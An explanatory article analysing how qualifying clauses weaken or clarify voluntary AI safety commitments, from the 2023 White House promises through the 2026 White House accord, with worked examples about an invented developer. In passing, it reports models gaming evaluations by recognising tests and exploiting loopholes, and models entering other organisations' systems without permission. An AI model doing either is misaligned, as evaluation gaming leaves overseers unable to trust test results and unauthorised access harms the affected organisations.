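# Qualifying clauses in voluntary AI safety commitments

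## What have AI companies promised, and what makes a promise qualified?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to take or avoid some action when no law requires it to. Developers of advanced AI models have made such commitments since 2018, some on their own initiative and some at the invitation of governments. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and hold back any that are too dangerous to release. Many of these promises contain a qualifying clause, which is any wording that limits when, how far or to what the promise applies. Typical examples are "where feasible", "as appropriate" and "unless a competitor proceeds".

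### The main instruments

The earliest commitments were statements of principle. In 2018, OpenAI published a charter and Microsoft set out six principles, including fairness and accountability. Google issued its own AI principles that year and listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons. Each company wrote its own text and was not accountable to anyone outside the company for following it.

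Governments became involved in 2023. That July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised, among other things, to test their systems before release with some help from independent experts, to invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. In September the White House announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability had made the same eight promises, which it described as a bridge to government action.

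The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed at first, and others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and to hold back a model if the company could not reduce the model's most severe risks below a limit set in advance.

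A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to required safeguards. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind days before the Seoul summit. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. It added that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legally required.

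In August 2026 a group of American companies agreed to let the government review their most capable models before release. The agreement grew out of an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order gives no agency the power to license models or clear them in advance, as Alston & Bird noted in *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. The administration had finished a framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), and presented it the next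 day to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several others.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at that meeting accepted the proposal. A developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would have only limited use of it. The arrangement reportedly applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

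Only the companies that attended have seen the details, and the White House had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Without the text, outsiders also cannot tell what conduct would break the agreement.

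It is debatable how voluntary the review is. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who regards the review as a system of "soft compliance" in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Two events from June lend her view some support. An export-control directive from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two models offline, and OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. After those events, a company might keep a voluntary promise mainly because it expects the government to intervene if it doesn't.

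The most recent promise is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive their reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the accord was a set of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The parties announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety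 commitments*).

### How a safety framework works

Safety frameworks are the most detailed of these instruments, and most disputes over qualifying clauses concern them. Under a framework, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further.

The company first sets a threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires more safeguards. A common threshold is the ability to give a person with little training real help in making a biological weapon. The company then tests new models against the threshold. Its staff, sometimes with outside testers, ask the model expert-level questions, give it practical problems, or compare how well novices do with and without its help. Because these tests are imprecise, a company may also set an alarm level below the threshold to give itself time to prepare before a model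 becomes dangerous.

The required safeguards apply once a model reaches the threshold, or once the company can no longer show that the model is below it. Security measures make the weights harder to steal. Deployment measures, such as filtering dangerous requests and monitoring accounts, limit what users can get out of the model. An executive, a committee or the board then reviews the test results and safeguards and decides whether to release, restrict, delay or stop developing the model. Some frameworks contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the required safeguards are not ready. This can be the most expensive promise in a framework, because a company that keeps it gives up revenue while its rivals continue.

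Something close to this sequence took place in 2025, when, Bengio and colleagues report, several companies tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers can overlook a dangerous capability. A company could therefore follow its framework exactly and still release a model that should have triggered the safeguards. Outsiders have trouble checking even whether a company followed its framework. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), which presents findings by the same international group of experts, describes implementation as mixed and the commitments as difficult to verify externally.

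### The parts of a promise

Readers can analyze any commitment by asking who makes it, what they promise to do, what triggers the duty, what standard they must meet, what exceptions apply, who judges, and who may amend the text. A qualifying clause can appear in the answer to any of these questions.

An invented developer, Larkspur, might promise, "Larkspur will not release any model that crosses its biological threshold until outside testers find that its safeguards block 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse." The table shows how a few words at each point would change the promise.

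| Part | Plain promise | Qualified version | Kind of clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Larkspur | "Larkspur's research division" | Scope definition: settles which models, releases or people the commitment covers |
| Act | will not release | "will make reasonable efforts not to release" | Feasibility caveat: limits the duty to what is feasible, practicable or reasonable |
| Trigger | any model that crosses the threshold | "any new flagship model that crosses the threshold" | Scope definition |
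| Standard | safeguards block 99 of 100 attempts | "safeguards are adequate" | Vague standard: a required level with no agreed test |
| Exceptions | none | "unless a competitor has released a comparable model" | Competitor clause: an escape clause, which suspends the duty in named circumstances, triggered by what rivals do |
| Who judges | outside testers | "outside testers, where Larkspur considers this appropriate" | Discretion clause: leaves the company to judge whether or how the duty applies |
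| Who may amend | not stated | "Larkspur may revise this policy at any time" | Amendment clause: lets the company rewrite the commitment |

These clauses weaken the promise in quite different ways. The competitor clause leaves it intact until a rival acts, and anyone can see whether one has. The word "adequate" weakens the promise from the first day, because Larkspur and its critics may never agree on whether the safeguards are adequate. Some clauses also make a promise more accurate. Larkspur cannot guarantee that competent outside testers will be available in the week it needs them, so including that caveat makes its promise more honest.

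A promise can leave a company as much room through what it omits as through a qualifying clause. The plain promise in the last row of the table has no amendment clause, but Larkspur can rewrite it anyway because no law and no other party holds the company to the text. The 2023 commitment to test systems before release is a real example. The White House summary of it contains no "where feasible" and no exceptions, so anyone searching for hedging words would wrongly classify it as plain. It sets no standard that a system must meet, so a company could test a model, find it dangerous, release it the next day and still have done the testing it promised. The commitments also do not specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as O'Brien and Miller noted when the White House announced them.

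### Force, breach, reinterpretation and abandonment

The force of a commitment is how far it changes what the company does when keeping it would hurt the company, for example by delaying a launch, losing a customer or letting a rival take the lead. Force is separate from whether the company keeps its word. If Larkspur promises to test its models and would have tested them anyway, it will keep the promise, but the promise has no force. Some of the 2026 accord may lack force for the same reason. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) observed in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of its steps in some form or had committed to them before.

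Force is hard to observe because it depends on what the company would have done without the promise. The day before the accord, as Rugaber and colleagues also report, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. A commitment may have prompted this costly decision, but so may the judgement of OpenAI's engineers or the public alarm that followed a series of hacking incidents involving AI models that summer. A halt of this kind is evidence of force only if there is some sign that it would not have happened without the promise.

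It is easier to see how promises fail. Suppose a Larkspur model crosses the company's biological threshold, the outside testers need three more months, and a rival is about to launch.

- **Breach** is conduct that the commitment's wording, fairly read, forbids. Larkspur puts the model on sale before the testers have finished.
- **Reinterpretation** means keeping the wording while adopting a reading that permits conduct others thought forbidden. Larkspur offers the model to two million subscribers as a "preview" and explains that a preview is not a release.
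- **Abandonment** means removing or replacing the commitment, with or without an announcement. Larkspur publishes a new policy that no longer mentions outside testers, and launches the following week.

Whether a company has broken a promise or reinterpreted it depends on what counts as a fair reading, and people will disagree about that. Many would call the two-million-person preview a plain breach. This can be disputed only because Larkspur never defined "release".

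In all three examples the same model reaches the public without the outside check, but a count of breaches would include only the early sale. Leaving out the other two favours qualified promises. Loose wording forbids less, so a company has fewer ways to breach it and more room to reinterpret it, and an amendment clause makes replacing the policy look routine. Imagine that ten companies make Larkspur's plain promise, ten others make the heavily qualified version, and all twenty come under pressure. Three companies in the plain group breach the promise by releasing early. In the qualified group nobody commits a breach, but two companies announce a new reading and three replace the policy. The qualified group therefore has fewer breaches than the plain group, none against three, but more failures overall, five against three.

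A promise can also stop constraining a company without being broken, an outcome that fits none of these headings. If Larkspur's promise had included the competitor clause and a rival had launched a comparable model, Larkspur could have released its own at once. Whether this counts against the clause depends on whether the public understood the condition when Larkspur announced the promise.

The central question about qualifying clauses is whether they predict that a promise will fail when the company stands to lose something by keeping it. They may, because a company that foresees wanting a way out will write one in. It is also reasonable to expect the opposite, that unqualified promises will fail first, because a company that has thought hard about what it can deliver will state its conditions, while a careless or insincere one will promise anything. Only cases where a company stood to lose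 something by keeping its word can test these expectations, since a company otherwise has little reason to break, reinterpret or drop a promise.

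## What does each kind of qualifying clause permit?

A qualifying clause in a promise lets a company do some things that the plain promise would have forbidden. The kind of clause determines how much more the company can do and who decides whether it has kept the promise.

Two texts contain almost every kind of qualifying clause. One is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies accepted at the Seoul summit and the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The other is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, better known as the OECD AI Principles. The governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted it in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Companies did not sign the OECD text, so a developer that ignores it breaks no promise of its own, but the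 governments addressed it partly to developers and used many of the phrases that companies use.

### The clauses in real texts

A feasibility caveat excuses a developer that cannot do what others ask of it. The OECD principles call on developers to explain, "where feasible and useful", what data and logic led a system to its output. If nobody knows how to get such an explanation out of a large model, a developer that offers none has not departed from the principle. Governments added the phrase in the 2024 revision, which also extended the duty to the sources of a system's data, so the caveat may have been a concession to secure the broader duty.

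In practice the developer decides what is feasible, because the governments named no one else to judge it. Outsiders can contest the developer's decision, since feasibility is partly a matter of fact. Once one company publishes explanations of this kind, its rivals will find it hard to argue that they can't. Elsewhere in the principles the governments wrote "where technically feasible", which doesn't excuse a company on grounds of cost. Where they wrote only "feasible", a company can argue that a measure is too expensive for it.

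Discretion clauses are harder to contest. In the Seoul text, companies agree to assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A company that assesses nothing until training is over can say that it did not consider an earlier assessment appropriate. It has clearly failed to meet the commitment only if it never considered the question, and outsiders would rarely learn of that. The same paragraph also refers to outside evaluators that governments "deem appropriate". There the government decides, so a reader has to check who is deciding before treating the word "appropriate" as a loophole.

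The Seoul companies also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable". Both standards are vague, and each company decides what counts as adequate or intolerable, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company could therefore release a model with safeguards most experts consider poor without clearly breaking the promise.

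The companies accepted some limits on this freedom. They are supposed to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, and a footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The vague standard in the Seoul text was thus meant to lead to more exact ones in each company's safety framework, but this has happened only in part. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the advocacy group grades AI companies, found that the newer frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were fuller but sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear authority for decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes the purpose of such frameworks as keeping risks at an "acceptable level", which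 is also a vague standard.

The Seoul text's promise of openness has an escape clause. Companies will tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, "except insofar as" this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. The risk exception is useful because a detailed account of how a model failed a biological weapons test could help someone repeat the failure. The commercial exception lets each company weigh its own secrets against the public interest. Companies should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted parties such as their home governments, though again only "as appropriate". Some safety frameworks have escape clauses with higher stakes, including the competitor clause in OpenAI's and the exception for rivals' conduct in earlier versions of Anthropic's.

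A scope definition determines whether the promise applies at all, before any of these clauses matter. The Seoul commitments cover "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A specialised model for designing proteins falls outside this definition, however dangerous it may be. A model that was among the best last year may also drop out of scope when rivals overtake it, although it can do as much harm as before. Scope can depend on purpose too, as in Google's 2018 pledge to avoid weapons "whose principal purpose" is to injure people.

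Amendment clauses let a company change its promise without breaking it. The signatories at Seoul wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they would publish updates with their reasons. A change therefore keeps the promise only if the company announces it. The clause covers how companies pursue the agreed outcomes, not the outcomes themselves, so a company that stopped managing severe risks altogether could not invoke it. Developers have reserved a similar freedom in their own frameworks, and METR notes that they may update these as they learn more about the risks.

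Labels such as "goal", "aim" and "recommendation" do more than narrow a duty, because a company that misses a goal has not broken its word. Almost every OECD principle uses "should", and the whole text is a recommendation. The OECD says its recommendations are not legally binding but carry "great moral force", and it expects governments to do their utmost to follow them. If a company says it aims to protect its model weights but assigns nobody to the work, critics can still fairly accuse it of never having had that aim. They would need evidence of its intentions, however, whereas to show that it broke a promise they would need only the result.

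### What "in the extreme" means

The most demanding sentence of the Seoul text commits companies, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. "In the extreme" may simply describe stopping altogether as the last in a series of measures. It may also be an extra condition, in which case a company whose model is slightly above a threshold could argue that its case is not extreme and continue developing or deploying the model.

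The first reading is more natural because the sentence goes on to state its own trigger, and a second, unstated trigger would make the first one pointless. The UK government's press release announcing the commitments, which uses the phrase "in the most extreme circumstances", does not settle the matter, and neither does the reaction of Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, he welcomed the companies' commitments to halt models that present extreme risks, but added that formal regulation would have to back them up.

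The word "cannot" also means that this sentence doesn't cover a company that could make its model safe but has not yet done so. The preceding sentence does, because in it companies agree to continue development and deployment only if they assess that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds. Each company makes this assessment itself. If it honestly but wrongly concludes that its safeguards are sufficient, it can release a model whose risks exceed the thresholds and still keep the promise.

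### Five releases under one promise

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, promises, "We will not release a model that crosses threshold T without safeguard S." Threshold T is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and safeguard S is a filter that blocks 99% of misuse attempts. Larkspur then releases five models that all cross T.

- **Release A:** Larkspur has a working filter but leaves it out, because installing it would mean missing a sales deadline.
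- **Release B:** The model answers in speech, and nobody in the industry can yet build a filter for speech that meets the standard.
- **Release C:** Larkspur installs a cheaper filter that blocks 70 attempts in 100.
- **Release D:** A rival has just launched a comparable model, and Larkspur launches without the filter to keep its customers.
- **Release E:** Larkspur gives 500 business customers an unfiltered "preview".

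All five cases would break the promise if it had no qualifying clauses. Each row of the table adds one clause to those above it, except the last row, which replaces the whole promise with a goal.

| Change to the promise | A: deadline | B: speech | C: weak filter | D: rival | E: preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | breach | breach | breach | breach | breach |
| Feasibility caveat: S applies only "where feasible" | breach | allowed | breach | breach | breach |
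| Vague standard: "adequate safeguards" instead of S | breach | allowed | disputed | breach | breach |
| Scope definition: "release" means sale to the general public | breach | allowed | disputed | breach | allowed |
| Competitor clause: "unless a competitor has released a comparable model" | breach | allowed | disputed | allowed | allowed |
| Amendment clause: "Larkspur may revise this policy at any time" | breach, unless Larkspur revises first | allowed | disputed, unless Larkspur revises first | allowed | allowed |
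| Discretion clause: safeguards apply "as Larkspur considers appropriate" | allowed, if Larkspur made the judgement | allowed | allowed, if Larkspur made the judgement | allowed | allowed |
| Label: "Our goal is not to release such a model without S" | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The feasibility caveat affects only one of the five releases, but that release may be the most dangerous. The plain promise requires Larkspur to hold back a model that nobody knows how to protect. With the caveat, Larkspur may release that model because protecting it isn't feasible. The caveat has this effect only if it qualifies the safeguard, where it turns a commitment to pause into a promise to use whatever protection exists. It would excuse nothing if it qualified "not release", because Larkspur can always refrain from releasing a model.

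The discretion clause comes late in the table because it would make most of the other clauses unnecessary. A company that may apply safeguards as it sees fit does not need a separate clause allowing it to respond to a rival. A company that writes a detailed competitor clause has probably assumed that the rest of its promise would otherwise bind it. The clause is therefore some evidence that the company takes its promise seriously, although a cautious lawyer might add one to a promise that was already loose.

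The number of allowed releases is also a poor measure of the danger. If the preview goes only to hospitals that Larkspur has vetted, release E could be safer than a full launch with the filter in place. A company that wanted to permit only such a preview would do better to define "limited preview" by the number and type of customers than to leave "release" undefined.

### Vague promises and conditional promises

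Some of these clauses make a promise vague, and others make it conditional. A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. Everyone may know that Larkspur's cheaper filter blocks 70 attempts in 100 and still disagree about whether it is adequate. A condition can be precise. If Larkspur's competitor clause applies only when a rival has started selling a model that scores above 80 on a named biology test, two people who know the score and the launch date will agree on whether it applies.

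Vagueness and exceptions can occur separately in a promise. "We will always use adequate safeguards" is vague but has no exceptions. "We will use safeguard S unless a rival's model scores above 80" is clear but has an exception. The Seoul exception to publication combines the two, because it names the circumstances in which a company may withhold information but defines them with the vague term "disproportionate". A company can also make a condition precise without strengthening the promise, for example by changing "a comparable model" to "any model scoring above 80".

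Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company kept a vague promise, even after seeing all the evidence. They can tell whether it kept a clear but conditional one, and they can judge in advance how likely the condition that would suspend it is to occur. If that condition is likely, even a clear and honest promise has almost no force. For example, if four rivals are a few weeks behind Larkspur, its precise competitor clause will probably suspend the promise before the filter has delayed a single launch.

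A company under pressure can reinterpret a word like "adequate" without changing its policy. It has much less room to reinterpret a score of 80, so it would probably have to keep the promise, break it openly or rewrite it.

### Can vagueness be scored?

Researchers first measured this kind of vagueness in website privacy policies. *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux, Reidenberg and Norton, 2016) sorts the vague terms in 15 of these policies into four categories. Conditions include "as necessary" and "as appropriate", and generalisations include "usually" and "typically". Modal words such as "may" and "might" leave open whether something will happen, and numeric quantifiers such as "some" and "certain" leave open how much or how many.

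They then showed readers pairs of statements containing different kinds of vague term and asked which was vaguer. People find it easier to compare two sentences than to give one of them a mark out of ten. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns many such choices into a single ranking. It assigns each kind of term a number, b, such that the chance of a reader judging term *i* vaguer than term *j* is

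exp(b*ᵢ*) / (exp(b*ᵢ*) + exp(b*ⱼ*)).

If "as appropriate" had an invented value of 1 and "usually" a value of 0, the model would predict that about 73% of readers would pick "as appropriate" as the vaguer term. The researchers ranked combinations as well as single terms, because adding a second vague word can make a statement seem more or less vague. In further surveys, people were less willing to share personal information when a policy was vaguer. The same four researchers used this work to build a score for comparing whole policies across companies in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (2016).

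A similar score for safety commitments would be quick to compute and hard for a company to accuse of bias, but it would miss much of what matters. Larkspur's precise competitor clause contains none of the listed terms, so it would add nothing to the score even though it permits release D. The 2023 promise to test systems before release would also add nothing, although it does not require a company to act on the results. The score also would not reflect who judges, because "as Larkspur considers appropriate" and "as the government considers appropriate" contain the same vague term.

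The categories also fit safety commitments imperfectly. Words such as "adequate", "robust" and "intolerable" set the standard in many safety promises, but they do not clearly belong in any of the four categories. Conditionality and vagueness need to be separated, but the category of conditions mixes them by including "as necessary", which is both conditional and vague. Readers also ranked the terms in sentences about personal data, and someone who finds "may" worrying in "we may share your address" might find it reassuring in "we may delay the launch".

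Another approach is to score what a company has committed to do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Unlike a count of vague words, such a checklist can detect omissions, but it requires more judgement because somebody has to choose and weight the criteria and decide whether a given passage meets them.

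### The White House accord, clause by clause

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a useful test because it is so short. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it goes by two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and consists of two pages, one of them for signatures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term does not limit the accord to some future technology. The six signatories made their promises about "frontier models", a term that published accounts of the text do not define.

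The press coverage doesn't make clear how strong the accord's main verb is. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the fullest account, describes four layers of controls that the document "mandates", while Mascellino writes that companies "should" establish them. The difference matters less because the closing sentence, which Webindia123 quotes, is worded as a promise, even if the earlier verbs are closer to advice. After noting that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, the signatories add that, whether or not anyone requires it, "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

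The first layer is robust internal controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. It is also to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the strictest phrase in the accord because "ensure" refers to a result, not an effort, so if it is read literally, a single intrusion would be a breach. The signatories had reason to know how hard this would be, since Mascellino reports that Anthropic had already disclosed four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Even so, after the next intrusion a company could argue that it had promised only to have controls aimed at preventing one.

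In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check. "As intended" is a weak standard for an audit, because the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If Larkspur had signed the accord and designed a filter to block 70 of every 100 attempts, an auditor who found that it blocked 70 could report that the control was working. The accounts of the accord also mention no duty to publish the audit. The auditor reports to the fourth layer, an independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the work and makes sure that the company deals with the auditor's findings.

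Published accounts of the accord describe no feasibility caveat, competitor clause or other escape clause. Like the 2023 promise to test systems, the accord is loose because of its standards and what the signatories left out. They set no threshold. Unlike the Seoul companies two years earlier, they also named no circumstances in which they would hold back a model. None of Larkspur's five releases would clearly break the accord. If Larkspur's internal team reported the missing filter as a problem, the company would have to install it, but could do so after launch.

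The September text also had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed on some deadlines in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

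These dates make parts of the accord much easier to check. Anyone who can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by 1 January will know whether it kept that promise. The other items bind companies less. Announcing a timetable commits a company only to making a further promise, and the company writes the minimum standards itself. The January board committee meeting is labelled an "aim", so a company could miss it without breaching the accord. As Stan also notes, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could hire one on time and wait years for a report.

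Nobody has the job of enforcing these commitments. On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement, Rugaber and colleagues reported. The task force formally adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. It has persuaded the companies to accept deadlines, which the accord did not do, but the December announcement attached no penalty to missing one.

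Trump described the accord as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms less grandly as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Taken at face value, Trump's phrase adds nothing to the companies' duties, since any sincere promise is morally binding on the person who makes it. But it makes it harder for a company that ignores the accord to claim afterwards that it had only stated a goal, because its chief executive or president stood beside Trump and did not object when he called it binding. The phrase does not settle what counts as ignoring the accord. People can blame a company for breaking a moral duty only if they can tell what the duty was, and each signatory still decides for itself what words such as "robust" and "independent" mean.

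## Why would anyone offer or accept a qualified promise?

A company that decides for itself what "robust" means is unlikely to break its promise, which is an obvious reason to choose the word. But companies also qualify promises they mean to keep, and governments knowingly accept qualified promises. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied similar behaviour in negotiations, business contracts and treaties. They give different reasons for vague words than for exceptions.

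### Vague words and private knowledge

A speaker may be vague because nobody would believe anything more exact. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't and sends a message before the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk when sending them costs nothing and doesn't bind the sender. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies.

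Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100. A government decides how much freedom to give Larkspur on the same scale and wants the two numbers to match, but Larkspur wants 10 points more freedom. If the government believed exact figures, Larkspur would report 70 whenever the truth was 60, so the government learns to ignore exact figures.

Two vaguer messages can still work. Let "low" mean a score below 30 and "high" a score above 30. The government responds to each message by granting the middle of its range, either 15 or 65 points of freedom. If the true score is 30, Larkspur would like 40 points, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it does not mind which message it sends. With a lower score it prefers 15, and with a higher score it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie.

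Messages can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things, as Crawford and Sobel also showed. If Larkspur wanted only 2 extra points, it could credibly distinguish up to five ranges, but if it wanted 25, the government could learn nothing from its messages. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, while one with exactly opposed interests can say nothing useful.

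A phrase such as "adequate safeguards" may therefore be vague because the public would discount any figure the company gave. But the theory of cheap talk covers only statements that nobody can check or penalise. If Larkspur says that its filter blocks 99% of attempts and lets outsiders test it, people have good reason to believe the number. The theory is therefore a poor excuse for writing "adequate" when a company could have offered a testable figure.

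### Why contracts stay vague

Businesses use vague terms even in contracts that a court can enforce. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) examines agreements to buy companies, which usually let the buyer withdraw if the company being sold suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale is complete. The parties could set a numerical threshold for such a change, such as a 30% fall in earnings, but they rarely do.

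One ordinary reason is that precise terms take longer to negotiate and may leave out an event nobody foresaw. Managers who expect to change jobs before any dispute arises, and advisers whose fee depends on the agreement being signed, have little reason to insist on precision. A party that proposes an exact definition of failure may also seem to expect failure.

*Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (Thomas 2023) puts strategic advantage first. A lawyer following the chart chooses the vague term if it gives the client a material advantage, and considers other reasons only if it doesn't. One such reason is that the other side could get around a precise rule, in which case Thomas sometimes recommends a vague term with precise illustrations. The companies at Seoul promised something similar when they agreed to give examples of "intolerable" situations.

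Choi and Triantis add that a vague clause can be useful because going to court is costly. A precise measure, such as a company's share price, is easy to apply but can mislead, because the price can fall with the whole market while the company's own business remains sound. With a vague clause, a seller who thinks the buyer has withdrawn without good cause has to sue. Suppose winning is worth $60 to the seller, whose chance of winning is 60% if the business is sound and 40% if it isn't. The lawsuit is then worth $36 on average to a seller with a sound business and $24 to one without. If suing costs $30, only the first has a reason to sue, so a lawsuit is evidence that the business is sound.

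This effect can make up for an unreliable court. In one of Choi and Triantis's examples, the parties lose an average of $11.30 under a vague clause, which the court decides correctly only 60% of the time, and $11.88 under a numerical measure that is right 75% of the time. The difference is small and would disappear if litigation cost much more. Choi and Triantis wanted to show that vagueness can be worthwhile, and did not measure how often it is.

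The ordinary reasons for vagueness apply to AI companies, but the argument about lawsuits mostly does not. It requires a judge who is at least somewhat accurate, and a cost of suing that deters weak complaints but not strong ones. No one has the authority to decide whether Larkspur's voluntary safeguards are "adequate". Critics can also accuse the company at almost no cost, so an accusation is weak evidence that they have a good case.

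The point about imperfect measures is more relevant because tests of dangerous capabilities are also imprecise, so a promise tied to a test score will sometimes require the wrong thing. This is a reason to let someone use judgement, but it doesn't show that the person should work for the company.

### Freedom above a minimum

Anyone who makes a rule for their own future conduct may later learn something that makes the rule unwise, or may be tempted to break it when it is wise. Amador, Werning and Angeletos worked out the best compromise between these risks for a person who wants to save money in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006).

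The person divides a fixed sum between spending now, *c*, and saving for later, *k*. A shock, θ, such as an unexpected bill, makes spending now more or less valuable, and nobody else can observe it. When making the rule, the person wants to maximise

θU(*c*) + W(*k*),

where U and W measure the satisfaction from spending now and later. When the time comes to spend, the person instead maximises

θU(*c*) + βW(*k*),

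where β is less than 1, so the future counts for too little. If outsiders could observe the shock, the rule could state how much to spend in each case. Because they can't, a person who is merely tempted can always claim to have a large bill.

Under a fairly broad condition on how often shocks of each size occur, the best rule is to set a minimum amount of saving and leave the person free to save more. The minimum constrains the person whenever the shock exceeds a cut-off, θ*ₚ*, at which θ*ₚ*/β equals the average of all shocks at or above θ*ₚ*. The minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger, which means a lower β. If shocks are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and β is 0.8, the cut-off is 1.33 and the minimum constrains the person a third of the time. If β is 0.5, the cut-off falls to 0.67 and the minimum constrains the person two thirds of the time.

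In a safety promise of this type, Larkspur would commit never to release a dangerous model unless its filter blocks at least 90 of every 100 attempts, and would decide for itself how far to exceed that. The discretion clause would do little harm, because it would apply only above the minimum. There is no minimum when "as appropriate" qualifies the whole duty, as it does in the Seoul promise to assess models before and during training.

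Amador and colleagues also explain why the person should get no extra freedom when the urge to spend is strongest. Beyond a certain point, the urge is greater than any real need could justify, so part of it must be temptation. For the same reason, a company's judgement may be least reliable when a rival is about to take its customers, which is when a competitor clause would release it from its promise.

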